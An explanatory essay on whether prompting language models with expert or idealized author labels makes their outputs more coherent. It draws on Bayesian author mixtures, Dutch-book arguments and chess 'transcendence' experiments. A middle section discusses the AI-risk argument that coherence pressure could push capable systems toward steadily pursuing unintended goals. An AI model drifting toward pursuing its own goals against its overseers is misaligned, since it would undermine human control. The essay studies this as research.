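# Conditioning pretrained language models on expert or idealized authors: does it make them more coherent?

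## Predictors, simulated authors and the meaning of coherence

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its developers train it on a large collection of books, articles, code and web pages, whose writers disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves. Conditioning the model on an author means giving it evidence about who is writing, for instance by heading the document "Reply by a professor of statistics", so that its predictions fit that kind of writer rather than writers in general. Does such evidence make the resulting text more coherent than the average writer's, and can it still do so when the writer is an ideal reasoner who never existed?

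### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define the model as a conditional probability distribution

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far (the context) and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. It can draw tokens in proportion to their probability (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy selection).

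During training, the model predicts each next token in real documents rather than writing its own text. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that of all writers who open a paragraph in a certain way, 70% go on to claim that coffee is good for the heart and 30% that it is bad. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 to these claims has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms), while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. The loss does not depend on coffee's actual effect on the heart. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) concluded that this kind of training optimizes a model to be realistic, which often means making the same mistakes people make.

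A model at this stage is a pretrained predictor, or base model. Give it a question and it may answer, but it may equally well add three more questions, as an exam paper would. ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models: their developers took a base model and trained it further to act as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how this goes at the AI company Anthropic. The developers feed in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. A base model can play the assistant too, after a fashion, if the context opens with examples; Askell and colleagues used fourteen sample conversations for this in 2021. Such a prompt leaves the network untouched and only conditions it. (Marks and colleagues think that post-training, too, mostly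 selects and refines one character out of the many a base model can predict.)

### Prompts as evidence about the writer

Training documents seldom come with a note on what their authors believed, yet those beliefs affect which words come next. So a model predicts better if it picks them up from the text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a short example. His prompt tells of Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall together in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model completed Pat's prediction with the two objects falling at the same rate. When the prompt made Pat someone new to the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the text went on to explain why this was incorrect. Pat is a character, though, and behind Pat stands a narrator who had the physics right in the second version as well. The edit changed what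 Pat believed and left the narrator alone. (The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was not a pure base model either, since OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions.)

Andreas reports a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans that varied the author implied by the prompt. They asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. About 38% of the answers were truthful with a neutral prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The professor prompt also contained truthful answers to unrelated questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from attributing the answers to a professor.

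Andreas also built an example small enough to check completely, an encyclopedia whose authors hold conflicting beliefs. A third of them believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The remaining third, the O-type authors, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the articles he then sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average state over A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of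 the time.

So a network trained on a collection that contradicts itself can produce consistent articles if something fixes the author it simulates. But A-type authors had written about a third of the training data, so the network had been trained on thousands of examples of their writing. Andreas also fixed the author by setting numbers inside the network, which is more direct than prompting.

The general picture behind these examples comes from janus, who published it in September 2022 and called this kind of model a simulator. The simulator is the learned rule for continuing text, and the characters and writers that appear when someone runs it are simulacra. In janus's account, the beliefs and goals in a model's text belong to the simulacrum, just as a wrong answer in an exam is the student's mistake and not that of the laws of physics that moved the pen. Andreas argued for a similar view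 from computational linguistics that December, and Shanahan and colleagues, who credit janus, developed it for chatbots the following May. The simulated author is the writer whose text the model is in effect predicting, as far as the context identifies that writer.

This author need not be one definite person. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot doesn't actually choose an object; each reply only has to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. Each transcript can therefore be free of contradictions even when transcripts from the same starting point disagree with each other.

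### Three forms of coherence

Coherence is agreement among a system's own answers and choices. Its simplest form is logical consistency. A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" Andreas opens his paper with a real example, a generated story in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but the mother always made it for the narrator in childhood.

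Probabilities can also be inconsistent. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) describes a person who gives "it will rain today" a probability of 0.5 and "it will not rain today" 0.6. That person should be willing to pay $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the first statement is true, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the second is. Exactly one of the statements will be true, so the buyer pays $1.10 and gets back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937 called degrees of belief coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A person whose degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

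The third form of coherence is that preferences should not run in a circle. Someone whose preferences do is open to what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a traveller with a ticket to Oslo prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. The traveller will pay a dollar to swap Oslo for Paris, another to swap Paris for Rome and a third to swap Rome for Oslo, ending up with the original ticket and three dollars less.

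These faults can be found without knowing the right answers, which makes coherence convenient to measure where no answer key exists. But coherent answers can still be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France as world champions. Everything else it outputs about football may be perfectly consistent with that mistake. Accuracy doesn't guarantee full coherence either, since a forecaster who is right nearly every day may still give probabilities that add up to 1.02.

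Coherence is also distinct from pursuing a goal. A correct tide table is consistent even though it has no goal, and a compulsive gambler can pursue one goal for years while holding beliefs so inconsistent that a bookmaker could exploit them.

### Why the question drew attention

Writers on AI risk have long disputed whether coherence nevertheless leads to goals. Dutch books and money pumps are among the results about expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values an agent assigns to outcomes. An agent whose choices do not maximize some expected utility will, in at least some situations, choose what is worse by its own standards. Some argue that capable AI systems will be under pressure to stop making such choices, from their makers and perhaps from their own efforts to improve. On this argument, the systems should therefore drift toward maximizing expected utility, and so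 toward steadily pursuing some goal, possibly one that nobody intended.

Critics answered that the theorems rule out no behaviour, since even a creature twitching on the floor maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Defenders replied that the pressure toward coherence acts on a system's internal preferences, and that it only needs to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. This reply seems right, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is and whether it applies to a system without anything like preferences.

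GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was a capable system that its developers had trained only to predict text. janus argued that the older theory had assumed capable systems would be agents, and that GPT-3 fitted it badly. The people in the training data are fickle, short of time and often irrational, and different passages record incompatible aims. A utility function summarizes such data poorly, so the best predictor of the data is not well described as a utility maximizer. Training by prediction also scores each token directly, without regard to its consequences, so it does not push the model to bring about any particular state of the world. If this is correct, how coherently such a system behaves depends on which writer its context indicates. Someone who asks for an extremely coherent writer might then get the sort of agent that the older argument warned about.

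### The ceiling argument and the reply to it

According to the ceiling argument, one cannot get such a writer from a pretrained predictor. The predictor imitates what people write, and people are incoherent, so its text should be no more coherent than theirs. Few dispute that people are incoherent, and Liu and colleagues (2025) start from that premise in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) defend the method behind the ceiling argument, which is to understand language models through the problem their developers trained them to solve. The essay *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* (2023) comes close to making the argument itself. It claims that nothing in pretraining directly promotes rationality, and that a model shows it only by emulating what it has seen elsewhere and may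 at any point begin to emulate something else.

The argument may even overstate the coherence of a base model with no conditioning. In the coffee example, two sampled continuations will contradict each other with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, even if every writer in the data has held one opinion for life. The model mixes the opinions of many writers, which makes it less consistent than each of them. Greedy selection would fix this particular fault, since it returns the majority view each time.

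Imitation of people may also not fully explain why models answer irrationally. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that seven models, like people, gave irrational answers to tasks from cognitive psychology, but that their wrong answers were often unlike the ones people give. Those models are now old, but errors that people don't make are hard to attribute to imitation, and a prompt that names a more careful person may not remove them.

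The best-known argument against the ceiling comes from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) supposes that the internet contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes whose product it is. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model has to factor each number to predict what follows it. The training task therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond that of the people who wrote the text. He adds that a model can predict an error without being prone to it, just as an actress can know a man well enough to play his mistakes without sharing them. Readers objected on the same page that the difficulty of a task does not show how well a given network will do at it. A later reviewer there thought the question was academic by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and post-training.

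Yudkowsky's point holds for a predictor's ability, but the simulated author still limits its behaviour. If that author is careless, a better predictor will reproduce the carelessness more exactly, whatever else the network could compute.

The reply that addresses behaviour is to prompt the model to simulate a different author. janus bases this on the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which says that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis is about what is possible, and janus warns that no particular prompt is sure to bring out the best a model can do. Early users still tried such prompts, and one whom janus quotes from Reddit told a model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and got the correct answer at once. This is a single anecdote, and it is about accuracy rather than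 coherence.

How far the model must go beyond its training data depends on the author it is simulating. An expert author is more careful than average, but the training data contain such writers, like the A-type contributors to the encyclopedia, so the model only has to pick up the cue and reproduce a habit found in the data. An idealized author is more careful or better informed than anyone in the data, so the model would have to extrapolate from the differences between careless and careful writers. The training data do include text that introduces a perfect reasoner, in science fiction and sales copy, but the people who wrote it were not perfect reasoners.

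## What probability theory says about conditioning on an author

One formula covers expert and idealized authors alike. For a predictor whose probabilities match the text it learned from,

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid \text{context}) \times p(\text{text} \mid a, \text{context})$$

The sum runs over every author $a$ who might have written the context. The factor $p(a \mid \text{context})$ is the probability that author $a$ wrote it, and $p(\text{text} \mid a, \text{context})$ is the probability that this author would continue it with the given text. The prediction is therefore an average of what the different authors would write, weighted by how likely each is to have written the context. In the coffee example, each writer is certain to make a particular one of the two claims, so the 70% comes entirely from the weights.

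A prompt that describes the writer acts on these weights. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid \text{context}) \propto p(a) \times p(\text{context} \mid a)$$

Each author starts with the weight $p(a)$, their share of the training text, and gains weight if they are more likely than other authors to write the words in the prompt.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorize, applies the formula to writing style, with one term for each author in the training data. *PICLe* (2024) applies it to personas and treats prompting as a way to raise one persona's weight. *SoK* also reports a theoretical result that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any author in the sum.

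Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the parts of a real document share a hidden cause, such as its topic, and that a network that infers the cause predicts the later parts better. This could explain why a network would learn to weigh up possible authors. They trained small networks on artificial documents with this structure, and the networks could then pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. But the order of the examples affected the results, which would not happen if each example counted as a separate piece of evidence about one hidden cause, so the inference only roughly matches the formula.

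The formula also implies that contradictions are more likely between documents than within one. When a program samples a document from an ideal predictor, each new token joins the context and shifts the weights toward the authors who would have written it. On average, the result is the same as picking one author at random according to the starting weights and letting that author write the whole document. Each document is therefore about as consistent as its author, like the articles from Andreas's network. A second document from the same prompt is a new draw, so it may have a different author.

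### Three consistent writers and a circular preference

Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim each wrote a third of a model's training text, and nothing in the prompt shows which of them is writing. Ida ranks three options A > B > C, Jon ranks them B > C > A, and Kim ranks them C > A > B. Someone asks the model to choose between each pair of options, in a fresh context each time. Ida and Kim prefer A to B, Ida and Jon prefer B to C, and Jon and Kim prefer C to A. Each of these choices therefore has a probability of two thirds, so greedy selection picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The model's preferences are circular, although none of the three writers' are, and this leaves it open to a money pump.

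This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with authors in place of voters. Sampling each answer doesn't help, because the answers then form a circle one time in three, compared with one time in four if they were chosen by coin toss.

Now let the prompt contain something that raises Ida's weight to 0.8 and leaves Jon and Kim with 0.1 each.

| Choice | Probability with equal weights | Probability with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
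|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| B over C | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| C over A | 0.67 | 0.2 |

Greedy selection now gives A over B, B over C and A over C, which is Ida's ranking. Sampling still produces a circle 17% of the time. Any weight on Ida above one half would have been enough for greedy selection, because the option she prefers on each either-or question then has more than half of the probability, whatever Jon and Kim prefer. Greedy selection also reproduces Ida's longer answers if she always answers a question in the same words, because each token that matches hers cannot lower her weight. These results apply to separate answers, and a predictor that acts over several steps can fail in other ways.

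Ida does not have to be an expert for this to work. A prompt that identified Kim, or a crank with firm opinions, would also remove the circle. If Ida, Jon and Kim are all professors of economics, heading the document "by a professor of economics" does not remove the circle, because it raises all three weights equally. Conditioning can make answers more coherent by singling out one writer or by favouring writers whose own answers agree with each other. A label such as "expert" is suited to the second of these, but it does not remove disagreement among experts.

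### How much evidence picks out an expert

Suppose experts wrote 2% of the texts that could begin the way a prompt does. The odds that an expert is writing are then 1 to 49. A cue in the prompt multiplies these odds by the ratio of its frequency among experts to its frequency among everyone else. A cue that is 20 times as common among experts raises the odds to 20 to 49, a probability of 29%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises them to 400 to 49, or 89%. So a single cue that looks strong still leaves the writer more likely to be a non-expert, and greedy selection may still return the non-experts' answer.

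Two cues are independent in this sense if experts who show the first are no more likely than other experts to show the second, and the same is true of non-experts. Real cues are seldom independent. People who put "PhD" after their name also tend to mention their university, whether or not they know much about the subject, because both belong in an author's note. Suppose that among texts with the first cue, the second is only twice as common for experts as for others. The odds that the author is an expert are then 40 to 49, a probability of 45%, which is still below half.

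People can also fake cues. Suppose 40% of experts call themselves experts and 2% of other writers do, a ratio of 20. If another 6% of the other writers start calling themselves experts to sell products, the ratio falls to 5, and the probability that a self-described expert is one falls from 29% to 9%. Anyone can write "I am an expert". A correct derivation is much harder to fake and should shift the weights further, but the prompt writer has to supply it.

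Studies of imitation suggest that it is hard to make a model write like a particular author through prompting. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested how well the model Qwen 3 32B could write posts in the style of 50 bloggers. Depending on the method, the model received five samples of the blogger's writing, a profile of their style, or samples together with contrasting ones by other people. On a measure of stylistic similarity, posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 against each other and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. All the methods scored below 0.626, so the imitations were less like the target blogger's posts than another blogger's posts were. More elaborate prompts may add little. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared simple and complex prompts for imitating the writers of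 reviews and found that the difference was generally small and, for some models, negligible.

These results are about style, and a prompt could conceivably make a model reason more carefully without making it sound like anyone else. The starting probabilities are also different in a post-trained model. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training selects one character, the assistant starts out far more probable than any blogger, and a few samples have to counteract that.

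### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that next-word prediction itself makes models incoherent and that no amount of data or computing power will fix this. For example, A, "the home team will win", and B, "the away team will win", cannot both be true. Asked whether each statement is true, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These token probabilities obey the axioms. But with greedy selection the model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", a contradiction that arises when the program turns the probabilities into words.

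The same thing can happen when the model's answers are themselves probabilities. In Goldstein's example, the model divides its weight among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are:

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. The likeliest answers for A and B are 30% and 40%, both from the top row. But for "A or B", the two lower rows both give 30% and together outweigh the top row, so the model answers 30%. Goldstein turns these answers into bets that each pay $100. The model buys a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 however the match ends. A person with the same doubts would take a weighted average of the rows instead of choosing between them. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent.

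Goldstein's example for preferences is essentially the circle of Ida, Jon and Kim with different numbers. He weights four rankings of A, B and C at 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so each step of the circle has a probability of 0.6.

The argument rests on some assumptions that Goldstein states. One is semantic coherence, meaning that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" derive from the probabilities of the statements in question, so that answers about A, B and "A or B" are linked. Real models do not always satisfy this. Some that learned a sentence of the form "A is B" could not complete "B is A", though GPT-4 was less prone to this than GPT-3. Goldstein also assumes that each question comes in a separate context and that the model is uncertain about likelihoods or preferences. For likelihoods, a footnote specifies that the most likely hypothesis must have less than half of the weight, and that the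 others must agree with each other on some question where they differ from it.

Goldstein accepts that the result need not hold within a single conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers of 30% and 40% may be certain that 70% comes next. He calls what emerges in this way the agent of the context, as opposed to the agent of the model, and it is gone once someone starts a new conversation. (He adds that if exploitable models are easier to control, short conversations may be safer than long ones.)

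Another reply is that the model's internal probabilities are coherent, whatever it prints. Goldstein answers that these probabilities do not work as beliefs do, because they only determine which word is likely and do not combine with desires to determine which action is best. That is an objection to calling the model an agent, but it matters less to someone who just wants coherent forecasts and can read off the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 while ignoring the printed words.

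Those numbers would be reliable if the model followed the mixture formula, because an average of coherent probabilities is coherent. It would also have to be consistent as evidence comes in. A model's answers under different author labels, weighted by how common the labels are, should average out to its answer with no label. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates what a failure of this sort can cost. If a predictor's present probabilities differ from the ones it should expect to have after an update, a bettor can extract a guaranteed share of its wealth of up to

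$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

where $D$ is the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities for any event. Suppose a model gives an event 50% now, but the probabilities it would give after reading the author's name average 60%. Then $D$ is 0.1 and the bettor can take about 9%.

The remaining replies change the token probabilities. In one, the model could settle its answers on A and B, then make "A or B" consistent with them by giving "no" a probability of 1. Goldstein objects that this would make it a worse predictor, since people who accept A also tend to accept "A or B", and the training text includes many such people's writing. In another, the model could put nearly all of its probability on one answer to each question about likelihood. Goldstein thinks training discourages this too, because people write many different things about likelihoods, and intermediate predictions fit such text best.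 He adds that developers use regularization, a correction against overfitting, which he says penalizes extreme predictions.

### Whether a sharper author condition escapes the result

Goldstein's case against extreme predictions applies when the context doesn't identify the author. Varied text calls for spread-out predictions only while the context leaves open which kind of text is being predicted. If a document is the log of a pocket calculator and its last line is "17 + 5 =", a good predictor gives 22 almost all the probability, and training rewards this. Similarly, if the context gives one careful forecaster more than half of the weight, and that forecaster has a fixed number for each event, greedy selection returns only that forecaster's numbers. This follows from the condition in Goldstein's footnote. His title is therefore too strong, since he has shown only that a predictor can be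 incoherent when the context leaves the answer uncertain enough.

An expert label may not make the model sure enough of who the author is. Goldstein quotes a prompt from a forecasting study by Halawi and colleagues that describes the model as "an expert superforecaster". But the three rows of his table could be three superforecasters, each coherent and each giving different numbers, in which case the label would not remove the Dutch book.

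Even a single author can give inconsistent answers when uncertain. Suppose all the weight is on one careful writer, who gives each team a 40% chance of winning. If the writer has to answer yes or no and picks whichever is likelier, the answers are again no for the home team, no for the away team, and yes to whether one of them will win. Goldstein cites some philosophers who think it reasonable to assert one's best guess in this way, even when the resulting assertions contradict each other. The writer can avoid the contradiction by answering "40%" for each team, so coherence depends on the format of the question as well as the author.

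The network must also be able to work out what the author would write. A mathematician who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper arrives at one product, but a model that must give the product immediately will be unsure of it, even if it is certain that a mathematician is writing. Marks and colleagues compare such failures to a novelist being unable to write a character cleverer than the novelist. They also describe how Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether 3 + 5 is 8, concluded that it is, answered that this was incorrect, and then retracted the answer. This all happened in one context, where staying consistent should have been easy. They guess that the network had combined two incompatible pictures of the assistant, one as knowledgeable and the other as someone who says no to trick questions.

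A test of whether an author condition makes a model more coherent should use the same author for every question, because two authors can each be coherent and still disagree. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing models within a fixed role for this reason. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) did this with 15 models, telling each one that it was a probabilistic forecaster. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and was asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. Each question was asked in a separate session. The paper measures incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. This was about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In one particularly bad case, a model gave two neighbouring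 ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, which add up to 0.78, but gave the combined range 0.82.

So a fixed forecaster role does not guarantee coherence. (Andrews and Sarkar did not test the models without the role, so it may still have helped.) Their results do not fit Goldstein's explanation very well either. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical each time, and averaging the five made only a modest difference. Goldstein did not expect answers this consistent, and they were still incoherent. That looks less like a mixture of forecasters than like one forecaster who works out each probability separately and gets some wrong. But GPT-OSS-120B is a post-trained model, and a base model might give more varied answers.

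Other changes to the prompt support the same conclusion. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the share of past returns in each range made its forecasts more coherent, whereas telling it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement made them much less coherent. Mentioning that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" also made them much less coherent, presumably because it pulled the estimates for an event and its opposite toward the same number. Asking about all 14 events at once helped most, removing nearly all of the incoherence without any change of author. This agrees with what Goldstein says about single contexts.

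Goldstein expects incoherence to be "utterly ordinary" in next-word predictors, however large they grow. But Andrews and Sarkar found a hundredfold difference in incoherence between the best and worst models, and *Revealed Rationality* cites earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice. These comparisons don't separate the effects of better prediction from those of better post-training, but they suggest that a theoretical barrier to coherence may matter little in practice.

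### An author who never existed

If nobody in the training data reasons perfectly, a perfect reasoner has a prior probability $p(a)$ of zero, and no prompt can raise it, because conditioning only multiplies the prior by a ratio. Given the heading "Answers by a perfectly rational statistician", a good predictor spreads its probability over the people who write such headings. Suppose 60% of them are novelists, 30% write advertisements and 10% write textbooks in which an imaginary perfect reasoner illustrates a theorem. Only the textbook authors are likely to work out the answers, and they write what they think a perfect reasoner would say, including any mistakes they make. The predictor should therefore predict the text likely to follow such a heading, which may differ from what an ideal reasoner would write.

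Extravagant praise of the author can therefore work less well than modest praise. Careful work ordinarily appears under a name like "Professor Smith", while *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* notes that an IQ of 9000 is a sign of fiction.

That answer applies to headings that occur in the data, or to ones much like them. For a prompt unlike anything in the data, the formula gives no answer. The training loss counts only contexts that occur, so the output depends on how the network generalizes. The network may have learned carefulness as a matter of degree from the differences between sloppy and careful writers, and could then extrapolate beyond the most careful of them. The mathematics neither rules this out nor guarantees it. Marks and colleagues prefer not to rely on it. If developers want an assistant with traits that no person or fictional character has shown, Marks and colleagues recommend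 writing examples and adding them to the training data, which gives the new character a starting weight above zero.

A predictor can also simulate an author better than any in the data without extrapolating. Suppose every careful writer knows how to answer a certain type of question but slips at random on 5% of them. Each writer then has a 60% chance of answering ten questions without a slip. A predictor that gives these writers all the weight puts 95% of its probability on the right answer each time. With greedy selection, it always picks the most probable answer, so it would get all ten questions right, or a thousand.

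This only works for mistakes that writers make independently. Many people judge an earthquake that causes a flood to be more likely than a flood, which is impossible because every such earthquake comes with a flood. If 60% of the careful writers make that mistake, greedy selection reproduces it every time.

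## Experiments in games, where skill can be scored

Chess is convenient for testing whether a predictor can do better than the people it imitates. Players have ratings based on their results, websites publish millions of rated games, and a chess engine can judge any single move. If weak players blunder independently of each other, greedy selection should remove most of their blunders, just as it would remove the random slips of equally careful writers.

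### A model that outplays the players it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data contained the moves and results but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts.

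They repeated this at different temperatures. At temperature $\tau$, a program usually draws each move with a probability proportional to

$$p^{1/\tau}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and as the temperature approaches 0 the program approaches greedy selection. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. The first was therefore playing nearly 500 points above the best players in its training data. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, and the one capped at 1500 never did.

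For the model capped at 1000, Stockfish also estimated the chance of winning after its moves and checked how often it found the best one:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain of two percentage points is an average over all positions, and most of it came from a few in which low temperature made a large difference. Such a small average gain is consistent with the large rise in rating, because weak players often lose by playing reasonably well until they make one serious blunder.

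Zhang and colleagues also proved that the low temperature is necessary in their setting, where every player is equally likely to have made any move. An ideal predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities. If the program samples from them at temperature 1, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's. At lower temperatures, its expected score can differ from that average. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the move with the highest average probability approaches 1, which they describe as a majority vote among the players.

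Suppose two players face the same position. Each finds the best move 45% of the time, but otherwise the first makes blunder X and the second makes blunder Y. A model that averages the two players gives the best move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. It plays the best move 45% of the time at temperature 1, 57% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always with greedy selection. If each player instead voted for their most likely move, the best move would get no votes. The model does better than such a vote because its average includes the players' second choices.

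Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. The moves in their data did vary less as the rating cap rose. However, they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, which isn't shown the board, cannot play much above 1500 whatever games it is trained on.

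### Mistakes that many writers share

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, moved from chess to written facts. They made up a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right under greedy selection, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Greedy selection worked better because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the random false beliefs were scattered over many wrong ones.

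Greedy selection doesn't help when most writers share a misconception, but a predictor can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of what there is about it. Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts and wrote mainly about those. With enough such experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Nobody had labelled the experts, but the subject of a question was itself evidence about who would be writing. For two writers $a$ and $b$, they show that sampling from the model can beat both only if

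$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where $r_a$ is how well writer $a$ does on a question and $g_a$ is the probability that $a$ is the one writing about it. In other words, the writer who is better on a question must also tend to be the likelier author.

This may well fail for a question like whether coffee is good for the heart, which many people discuss without having studied it. An expert label could help there because the subject alone doesn't indicate whether the author is an expert.

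In a third experiment, the questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as where someone was born and what language people speak there. This comes closest to an idealized author, who would know more than any one of the experts. A larger model, with a billion parameters, answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, which split each question into two that individual experts could answer.

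### The model's estimate of who is playing

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether chess models that receive no ratings still estimate players' skill from their moves. It applied linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to two networks trained on 16 million Lichess games. A probe on the larger network distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 69.3%, so nearly half of the improvement over a coin toss was available without training the network.

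Karvonen then changed the estimate. Subtracting the network's average internal state in 2,000 games by weak players from its average state in 2,000 games by strong players gives a "skill vector", which can be added to the network's state while it plays. The larger network played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level in each condition. These are its scores, with a draw counting as half a win:

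| Start of the game | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so a good predictor will predict more bad moves. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector overrode that evidence and recovered much of the lost strength. The exact figures may be too favorable, because the probe had not been trained on random openings and Karvonen reports the best vector settings found. The same thing could happen in text. A prompt full of spelling mistakes and muddled reasoning is evidence of a careless author, and a model may continue it carelessly even if it could do better.

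The vector helped very little in games from the standard starting position. Karvonen suggests that the training games, with an average rating of 1690, were already better than the network could play. Asking for a stronger player cannot make the network produce moves beyond its ability. This result also gives some support to the simpler explanation for the model capped at 1500, since Karvonen's larger network had the same number of parameters as Zhang and colleagues' networks.

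Other chess models, such as Maia-2, receive the rating directly. Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players in 11 rating bands. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when given a low rating and found the best move when given a high one. In these positions it chose the best move 14% of the time for ratings below 1200, 62% for 1400 to 1599 and 89% for 1800 to 1999. They had selected the positions for this improvement, so the figures don't measure how much a higher rating improves play in general. But the network and the positions were the same at every rating, so the change in rating alone accounts for the difference.

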